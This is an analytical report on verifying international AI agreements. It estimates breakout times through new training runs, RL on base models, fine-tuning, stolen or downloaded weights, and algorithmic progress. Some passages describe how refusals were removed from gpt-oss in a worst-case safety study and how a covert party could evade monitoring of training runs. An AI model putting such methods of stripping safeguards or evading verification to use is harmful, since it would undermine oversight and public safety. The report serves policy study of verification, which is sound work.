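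Graham Pearson, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, British specialists who had followed the talks closely, called the rejection a huge mistake. They thought Washington should have compared the protocol with the existing convention, which had almost no means of checking anything, rather than with perfect verification. Defenders expected declarations and visits to build up a picture over the years of what was normal at each site, not to catch a weapon being made. A cheat would then have to keep a false story consistent in front of experts, and a discrepancy would give grounds for an investigation. They also pointed out that the United States had accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that its negotiators had pressed for weaker visits before it complained that the visits were weak.

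The American objection about warning was sound, and the defenders mostly did not contest it. They argued that inspections deter violations and build up evidence over time. Iraq's growth medium supports their case, since a paper trail remained years after the agent had left the tanks. The separate objection about secrets would apply equally to AI companies. The defence is weaker on what happens after a violation is discovered. When Yeltsin confessed to nearly twenty years of violations, Britain and the United States imposed no penalty on Russia and responded with an agreement on reciprocal visits, which lapsed within a few years.

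## How long does it take to build a dangerous AI system?

Developers build a modern AI model in two stages. In pre-training, they train a new model on an enormous amount of text, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but little skill at carrying out tasks. In post-training, they train the base model further, now largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A party that decides to break an agreement doesn't have to go through both stages, because it may already have a base model, or a finished model that it can fine-tune, or it may copy someone else's model. It could need anywhere from a couple of hours to a couple of years, depending mainly on what it starts with.

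### A new training run

The length of a training run comes from the division already given for AI breakout time:

run time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

A chip's effective speed is lower than its advertised speed because it spends much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that large runs achieve 40% of peak speed, which is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for an H100.

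Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists xAI's Grok 4 (2025) as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Two hundred thousand H100s, which together deliver 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second, would finish a run of that size in 72 days. The same run would take 24 months on 20,000 chips and a week on 2 million.

The effective speed is the least certain number in this estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 200,000 chips would deliver in 51 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training runs at only 15–35% of peak speed on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At those speeds the run would take between 84 and 195 days. DeepSeek-R1 gives a rough check. DeepSeek reported about 2.9 million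 H800-hours for the model and its base. If the training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each chip did 3.8 × 10^14 FLOP per second, close to the speed assumed in the 72-day estimate.

Epoch estimates that the computing for Grok 4's training run cost $490 million, at a rent of about $2 per H100-hour. A government that wanted to keep such a run secret could hardly rent enough chips for it, and buying 200,000 H100s at 2025 prices would cost around $6 billion.

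Starting a 24-month training run would not make sense, because methods and chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that when a run would take longer than about nine months, it is quicker to wait and start later. Its model assumes that better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violator with a fixed stock of 20,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting eight or nine months and then training for eleven, about 19 months in all. If the agreement also slowed research on training methods, waiting would save less time.

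According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Gathering that much computing power for a single run is harder. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, though these are newer and faster than H100s. Berg and Ho think an American national project could gather 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. By the formula, that many could repeat Grok 4's run in 13 hours, but no real run would be compressed that far, because training proceeds in steps that each build on the last.

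The training run is now barely an obstacle to building a system with older capabilities. Lee (2025) calculated in December that the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month. GPT-4 had been the most capable model in the world less than three years earlier.

### What the formula leaves out

The final run is the smaller part of the work. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 9.6% of total spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. The sample is small and the estimates have wide error bars, but the pattern holds at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

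Experiments take calendar time as well as money, because the result of one decides the design of the next. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that before an expensive run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Berg and Ho suggest that such work may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer, and much more human effort, than it had expected. Runs can also fail. A 72-day run that fails halfway through and has to start again takes 108 days in total.

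The formula also assumes that the chips are installed and have power. xAI built Colossus, the data centre where it trained Grok 4, in just over four months, but Berg and Ho remark that even 16 months would usually be very impressive for a project of that size. A party that had to build first would therefore need more than six months at xAI's pace, or about 18 at the slower one. Testing the finished model also takes time. When Z.ai finished a model with strong hacking skills in August 2026, it set aside two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards before releasing the weights, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. A cheat could skip the safeguards, but it would still have to test the model unless it was willing to use a weapon it didn't understand.

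How much preparation counts toward the breakout time depends on what the agreement permits. Leading developers run experiments all the time. If an agreement bans only large training runs, a developer can lawfully test its methods, prepare its data and train its staff, so that only the final run remains when its government decides to cheat. For such a party, with 200,000 chips already running, two to three months is a reasonable estimate of the breakout time.

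A party further behind would have to do the experiments itself or learn from those who had. Denain and Wu describe several ways to learn, including publications, rumours and training on the output of leading models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for such training. MiniMax also spent the largest share on final runs, as one would expect of a company that relies on others' experiments. Z.ai is also behind the frontier, but its share is close to OpenAI's, so the evidence that companies can catch up cheaply is suggestive at best.

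### More training on an existing base model

In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the computing to turn its base model, DeepSeek-V3, into DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000 on 512 H800 chips. It assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, which implies 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days. The base model had cost about $5.6 million, or 95% of the combined total. Similarly, uranium enriched to 19.75% has already undergone about 90% of the separative work needed for a bomb. Neither of DeepSeek's figures includes the cost of earlier experiments.

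For that money, DeepSeek got a model that it reported to be comparable to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. Anyone could have started from the same base model, because DeepSeek had released its weights a month before R1.

The twelve-day figure is from early 2025, for a model far smaller than today's largest. RL also uses chips inefficiently, because the model spends most of its time generating attempts, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume that RL runs at 5–20% of peak speed in one part of their article and 1–10% in another. Suppose a party wanted to add 5 × 10^25 FLOP of RL, a tenth of Grok 4's total. At 10% of peak, 200,000 chips would take 29 days, compared with seven at the speed assumed for pre-training. With 20,000 chips, it would take more than nine months. Large-scale RL on a base model can therefore take months rather than weeks for a party with few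 chips.

In a more recent case, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3, built on the same base model, on 14 August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company credited all of the improvement to more RL and to synthetic environments for the model to practise in. The table gives some results from Z.ai's release page for *GLM-5.3* (2026), with the best American score in the same comparison.

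| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding security flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 (long computing tasks) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 34.6 |

Z.ai says that the hacking skill "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up the training. Z.ai took these measurements itself and has an interest in a good score. The gap of about two months between the models is also only a rough guide to the training time, since Z.ai may have begun work on GLM-5.3 before it released GLM-5.2. Even so, a model that could exploit few of the flaws in the test became one that could exploit many within a few months, without new pre-training.

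### Fine-tuning a finished model

OpenAI carefully tested this route before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, its first openly downloadable language model in years. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so OpenAI's staff wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good software for RL and a computing budget of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, $2 million buys a million hours, which 4,000 H100s would use in about ten days.

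Researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to produce one version of a model that no longer refused harmful requests, and then versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They tested whether any of these would reach the level that OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving real help to novices who want to create a known biological threat.

Removing the refusals was easy and left the model's general ability intact. The biology scores then rose a good deal. On one set of questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained one passed the rough human expert baseline of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. On OpenAI's biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one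 point on one test and scored lower on all the others. OpenAI's o3 was below High. On tests by SecureBio, an independent non-profit, the two models were about level.

Retraining hardly improved the model's hacking ability. The gain on professional-level competition problems was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods of drawing out its ability added at most four percentage points. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

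In biology, the extra training mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a web browser, and only part of it to greater skill. They had not expected a large improvement, because gpt-oss had already undergone a lot of RL, and they acknowledge that their specialist training data was small and incomplete.

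GLM-5.3 seems to be evidence for the opposite view, and the way the OpenAI model failed may explain why. That model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising lines of attack, which are weaknesses that would hurt it on any long task. The jump on Terminal Bench suggests that Z.ai's broader training improved the skills needed for long tasks, and the hacking scores rose with them. If this explanation is right, a few weeks of narrow fine-tuning on a well-trained model will reveal what it can already do, while a larger programme of post-training can give it new abilities. But this is based on only two cases, and the evidence for one of them is a company's own scores.

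An agreement would have to treat both as routes to a breakout. A party that has a model with hidden dangerous knowledge needs only to remove the model's refusals, which monitoring for large training runs would not detect.

### Copied weights

Copying an existing model takes the least time. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, or 753 GB at one byte each, which an ordinary gigabit connection can download in under two hours. Two servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to run the model, and the MIRI draft agreement would allow a facility to have up to sixteen H100s without monitoring.

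Running the model is cheap too. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper estimates that a long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. AISI thinks the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, though neither model completed it. Built-in safeguards barely hindered the testers.

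Copying a closed model is harder than copying an open one because the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, so a copier has to steal them. This takes no more money or chips, but it does take the skill of a first-rate intelligence service. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites research suggesting that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years. If a party secretly kept the weights of a dangerous model from before the agreement, its breakout time is close to zero.

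### Why the starting stock matters most

The table compares the routes using figures from the cases above. The gpt-oss figures are based on 4,000 H100s and the full range of a seven-figure budget.

| Route | Case | Chips | Computing cost | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Grok 4 | 200,000 H100s | $490 million | 51–72 days, plus preparation | A large team with experience of such runs |
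| RL on a base model | DeepSeek-R1 | 512 H800s | $294,000 | 12 days | An expert research team |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | gpt-oss-120b | 4,000 H100s | $1–10 million | 5–52 days | Specialists with good RL software |
| Copying | GLM-5.3 | 16 H100s to run it | About $500,000 to buy the chips | Hours | Little for open weights, a great deal for theft |

A party that already has a base model needs a few hundred chips instead of thousands or hundreds of thousands. Doubling the number of chips at most halves the length of a training run, whereas a better starting model can make the run unnecessary. Estimates of breakout time therefore depend most on which models a party already has, and every party has at least those that anyone can download.

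AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. In simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI concluded that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, likewise found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of a model from December 2025.

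In October 2026, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index that combines several cyber tests. The model was released in August, so it was level with the closed frontier of January or February. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps it has ever recorded, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its July figures could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, and on Epoch's index GLM-5.3 had not yet repeated them. A joint test by AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a similar result. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

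If the lag nevertheless stays at four to seven months, a capability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available for download between May and August, even to a state with no AI industry. That state breaks no agreement by waiting, unless the agreement also covers the release of weights. If governments froze the most capable models but left open releases alone, the whole world might catch up with those models in half a year. Nobody can take the weights back after release. Hugging Face, the site that hosts GLM-5.3, counted 410,074 downloads of the model in a single month.

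AISI's figures cover only hacking, and it declines to draw conclusions about other abilities. They may slightly overstate the closed models' advantage, since AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open ones. Downloadable models hardly matter to a state that has its own leading developer, since it would start from that developer's newest model, released or not.

### Which threshold counts as dangerous?

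Each of these is the time needed to reach some level of capability or some number of FLOP, and people disagree about which threshold should count. The choice of threshold changes the answer more than any uncertainty about chips. The table uses the run-time formula with 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per H100.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | On 20,000 H100s | On 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
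| 10^24 | Limit in the MIRI draft agreement | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, extra duties for developers | 14 days | 35 hours |
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 5 months | 14 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Estimated scale of Grok 4 | 24 months | 72 days |

Advocates of a low limit want it to give other parties time to respond before a violator can build a dangerous model, even though a party could cross the limit in less than two days. If models only become dangerous at around Grok 4's scale, a party with 20,000 chips that crosses the MIRI limit would still need almost two years of training to reach that scale. The JCPOA's 3.67% cap on enrichment, far below weapons grade, worked in the same way. But a low limit also bans many harmless models, and it provides this time only if models become dangerous far above it.

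Training computation, measured in FLOP, is a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 took less of it than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench with no additional pre-training, so a limit on pre-training alone would not have covered this improvement. Scher and Thiergart, who use pre-training as an example of something to verify, call it "a highly imperfect proxy for risk". Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a model exceeds a given threshold. Epoch AI estimates from remarks about cost that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

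The alternative is to define the threshold by capability, as OpenAI does with "High". This is closer to what governments care about, but the developer has to train the model before anyone can test it, and by then a breakout may be over. The result also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 has caught up with the best American models in the comparison on CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, but is more than 20 points behind on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them. The model would therefore breach an agreement based on the first skill but might not breach one based on the second.

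Developers and governments also differ over what to compare a model with. OpenAI judged gpt-oss largely by how much it added to what people could already download, and concluded that it added little. That comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every developer uses it in turn, each can truthfully conclude that its model adds little while the capability of downloadable models rises to a level nobody would have approved in one step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

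Epoch and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase after the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. People who think the alarm over hacking is premature can cite this result, but the September poll came only weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

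Scher and Thiergart ask whether the danger lies in having more capable AI than everyone else or in reaching a certain level of capability. If the danger is a decisive lead, the parties need to watch only those with the most chips, because whoever has the most computing power tends to have the most capable model. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the parties would have to watch everyone who can reach it, and that group grows each year as training gets cheaper. They would eventually have to watch people running finished models as well as those training new ones. Small models already run on laptops, so if one became dangerous, Scher and Thiergart think governments might have to monitor laptops too.

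## Does algorithmic progress make a compliance check obsolete?

With the training methods of 2025, a party with 20,000 H100s would need about 24 months to train a model on the scale of Grok 4, so inspectors who visit every three months would have plenty of time to notice. But algorithmic progress shortens the run each year, even if the party buys no chips and breaks no rule. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three a year, the run takes eight months after one year and under three months after two. If it falls by a factor of six, the run takes four months after one year and about three weeks after two.

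A clean inspection in the third year would therefore give much less assurance about the future than one in the first. How fast that assurance shrinks depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which published estimates put at about 3x to 60x a year.

### Estimating the rate

The ideal way to measure algorithmic progress would be to train a model with the methods of 2020 and the computing power of 2025, and compare it with a modern one. That would mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars on an obsolete design, so researchers infer the rate of progress from existing models instead. They need to know each model's training computation, performance and release date, but companies often keep the training computation secret.

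The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the total efficiency gain they found at about 22,000 times, or roughly threefold each year. This covers only pre-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the 2024 team gives the annual rate a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times on updated data. He also concedes a serious criticism: the statistical model assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, so the true rate could be much slower.

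In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), researchers at Epoch AI first combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that capability depends on training computation like this:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation raises the score, and b measures the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Three such families were available, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to the score. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can use a year of that improvement to reach the same score with less computation, by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

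The weakest part of the estimate is k, which is based on twelve models. LLaMA 2's value of k gives algorithmic progress of about 4x per year, and LLaMA 3.1's gives about 20x. Across the model families, including statistical error, the range is 1x to 50x. A rate of 1x would mean no progress, which is hard to believe, while at 50x an annual inspection would be almost useless.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16 to 60 times a year. Aaron Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft agreement, chose a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He then measured how quickly the least computation any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the average weighted by his confidence in each score was 57-fold.

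The individual results ranged from a twofold fall a year to a 30,000-fold one, approximately, which a critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. He suspected that two expensive models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the results. According to Scher's full post, leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. MIRI wants an early halt to AI development, and fast progress strengthens its case for acting quickly. But the critic also thought 3 was too low for the quantity Scher was measuring.

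Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the training computation needed to match a model that already exists. Catching up is easier than being first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. A party trying to match a foreign model should therefore expect to progress at roughly Scher's rate. If an agreement stops everyone before the forbidden capability exists, there is no stronger model to learn from, and the slower frontier rate is a better guide.

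The Epoch AI essay puts the overall rate of algorithmic progress, including post-training, at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. It calls this a guess that could easily change.

### The shelf life of a limit

Inspections give enough warning only if the inspection interval P is no longer than the breakout time B minus the response time R. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, the breakout time after t years is B/r^t. Inspections stop guaranteeing enough warning when this has fallen to P + R. Solving for t gives the shelf life of the limit:

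shelf life in years = ln(B/(P + R)) ÷ ln r

If the breakout time is 24 months, inspections are three months apart and a response takes three months, B/(P + R) is 4. The shelf life is then about 1.3 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, and 0.8 years if it improves sixfold. The table shows the shelf life at other rates.

| Rate per year | Source of the rate | The 24-month run after one year | After two years | Shelf life |
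|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 8 months | 2.7 months | 15 months |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4 months | 20 days | 9 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI essay | 10 weeks | 7 days | 7 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6.5 weeks | 3 days | 6 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 12 days | 5 hours | 4 months |

The shortest times in the table are only arithmetic, and a real training run could take longer because its steps must happen in order. But even at the slowest rate, the shelf life is under a year and a half, and it would be shorter if the party's stock of chips also grew.

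A shelf life is hard to extend because it depends on a logarithm. Doubling the initial breakout time, or halving P + R, adds only the time it takes for the computation needed to halve. That is about eight months if it falls by a factor of 3 a year, under five months at a factor of 6, and two months at a factor of 60. Suppose inspectors replaced their quarterly visits with constant monitoring, which brings P close to zero. At a factor of 6 a year, the shelf life would grow from nine months to fourteen. After that, breakout would take less than the three months needed to respond, so better monitoring could not extend the shelf life further.

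Changing the rate r affects the shelf life much more, because r is in the denominator. For a shelf life of five years in the same example, r could be at most 1.32, which means the computation needed for a given model could fall by at most about a quarter each year. When r is 6, it falls by 83% a year.

### Test results also expire

If an agreement limited capability instead of FLOP, inspectors would have to test models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures capability as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Epoch AI found that its own capability scale predicted METR's horizons well. On that scale, the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months.

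If the length of task that AI models can do doubles every four months, a year-old result for a country's best model is one-eighth of the current figure. If inspectors found last January that a laboratory's best model could do two-hour tasks, they should expect its successor to do sixteen-hour tasks this January. The same paper elsewhere gives a rounded doubling time of five months, which would make the expected figure about ten and a half hours.

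A test of one model stays valid for longer, since its weights don't change unless somebody trains it further. But developers keep finding ways to get better performance from finished models. According to the Epoch AI essay's summary of Davidson and colleagues (2023), a single post-training improvement usually helps a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training computation would. A model could therefore pass an inspection in January and be well over the limit by June, without any new pre-training.

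METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set, so it can't reliably compare two models that both exceed 16 hours. For an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. If governments agreed to ban any model that could do a week's work on its own, they could not use METR's tasks to tell whether somebody had built one. Extending Epoch AI's trend to October 2028 gives a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. To measure that, METR would need tasks that take skilled people months.

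General benchmarks change too. In September 2025 a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that within a year somebody would train a model that scored 65 with about a twentieth of that computation, and his critic predicted about a thirteenth. The deadline has passed, but the current index can't be used to test either prediction, because Artificial Analysis has revised it. The leading models scored 53 on the version described in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026). An agreement that banned any model scoring above 65 would have had to specify the version, and its parties would have had to keep running that version long after most developers had lost interest in it.

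Governments could still use public test scores to tell when progress has sped up and a limit needs revising. Epoch AI's researchers tested a method for this on simulated data. It detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, provided that all models sped up and the data were not too noisy. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. It also cannot detect progress in a model that its owner keeps secret.

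Scher and Thiergart also think it is difficult to ensure that inspectors are testing the right model, and they describe the science of evaluations as still at an early stage.

### Do new methods need large experiments?

The shelf-life formula assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on computing power. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limits on computing power might slow progress by themselves.

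Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT tested several well-known improvements on small models and found that together they saved less than a factor of ten in computation. They estimate that 88% of the historical efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. In their experiments, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. They conclude that small developers have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest.

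If that is right, a small hidden cluster would improve more slowly than the 3 to 60 times a year in the estimates, which mostly come from large models. But the MIT experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10^23. They didn't test post-training improvements, and for data they relied on other people's estimates. The Epoch AI essay attributes much of the recent progress to data, partly because models have improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that some advances work at any scale, citing DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite hardware restrictions.

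Peter Barnett of MIRI studied how much computation researchers needed to develop 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used to pre-train two leading open models (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). About half would have been possible under a cap on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took negligible computation. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. The sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored could repeat them in less than two hours.

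The transformer shows how both findings can be true. Its inventors needed very little computing power to find it, but most of its value appeared only when developers trained much larger models with it. A small hidden team could therefore discover a better method but would need a large run to learn how good it was. The MIRI draft would allow approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, 25,000 times as much as the transformer experiments used. A developer could test new methods in those runs unless inspectors checked which methods it used.

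Barnett's catalogue probably understates how much computation innovation takes. It counts only the published experiments for successful ideas, and leaves out failures, later tests at larger scale, work on post-training and everything companies kept secret. The computation behind each innovation has also been growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation among those that need significant computation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level would start to slow progress. But researchers under a cap would also have a strong incentive to find methods that need less.

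AI systems that do research themselves would strengthen both sides of this argument. They could produce far more ideas with the same number of chips, but they would still need chips to test them. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* that a shortage of chips and the length of training runs would slow such systems but not necessarily stop them, since better methods also let experiments use less computing power. It thinks they could produce dramatically more advanced models within months on a fixed stock of chips. The Epoch AI essay expects computing power to be a stronger constraint, but still gives something like a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient in a single year once AI does the research.

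### What reaches a hidden project

A covert project benefits from other people's discoveries only if it learns about them. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, compares three levels of openness. Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly all their code, methods and experiments, but model weights and much of the training data stay inside guarded data centres. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a physical security boundary but can come and go, and auditors send out partly redacted reports. Under algorithmic security, the researchers and auditors live on site and cannot leave or send messages out.

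One Plan A author has used these to estimate how much progress would reach a covert project. He assumes that half of all capability progress comes from algorithms and data, and the other half from training computation, which a covert project can benefit from only by stealing weights.

| Level of openness | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Progress reaching a covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
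| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

His table labels the figures for algorithms and data as the share "defended", but his arithmetic works only if they are the share leaked. Half of 67% plus half of 10% is about 38%. If 67% were defended, the result would be 21 or 22%. The transparency supplement lists the same three figures as leaked.

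Suppose that the parties' own progress continues at a factor of 6 a year, and that a covert project discovers nothing itself but gets the leaked share of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale. The shelf life is then nine months divided by the share that leaks. With these estimates, it is 14 months under total transparency, 20 months under filtered transparency and five and a half years under algorithmic security. Secrecy would have to be extremely strict to lengthen the shelf life by much.

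The supplement describes its figures as very rough estimates by people who are not security experts. It does not say how quickly the leaks would happen, and a leak that takes three years is very different from one that takes a week. The low figure is also the hardest to achieve, because somebody who understands an algorithm can often remember it. Large datasets are harder to smuggle out, so if the Epoch AI essay is right that data accounts for most progress, less might leak than these estimates suggest. Leaks also matter only for a party that didn't make the discoveries. A government that breaks out with its own leading developers already has everything they know.

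The AI Futures Project recommends total transparency, even though it leaks the most, because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. It would protect model weights partly by limiting outgoing data from each research centre to about a megabyte a second. At that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need about 12 days to send out a terabyte of weights. A public database would also receive a copy of everything sent.

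Openness also makes declared developers easier to check. A METR researcher who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence argues that once people agree a practice is dangerous, verifying that nobody is doing it would be almost trivial, because outsiders could look. The rules would not need to cover every case in advance. She accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. Openness would therefore also give covert projects better methods.

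### Lowering the limit

If algorithmic progress weakens the limit each year, the parties could lower it each year. The MIRI draft allows them to revise its thresholds after the agreement takes effect. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, then to hold capability constant the parties would have to lower the threshold for banned runs from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. If they never lowered it, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as Grok 4 after about six years at that rate, three and a half years at 6 times a year and 18 months at 60 times a year.

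The parties would first have to agree on the rate of algorithmic progress. After one year the right limit would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP if efficiency improved 3 times a year, 1.7 × 10^23 at 6 times and 2 × 10^22 at 50 times, and the evidence doesn't rule out any of these rates. Each government could choose an estimate that suited its own companies. Every cut would also outlaw runs that were legal a few months earlier, so the limit would probably tend to fall more slowly than it should.

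Small clusters would become a problem even if the parties lowered the limit on schedule. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks threefold each year. If 16 H100s is the right threshold today, it would be about 5 next year and 2 the year after. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the threshold would fall below one chip within two years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that limits on computing power would probably become unworkable if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer graphics card. He lists continued algorithmic progress among the changes that would be almost impossible to reverse.

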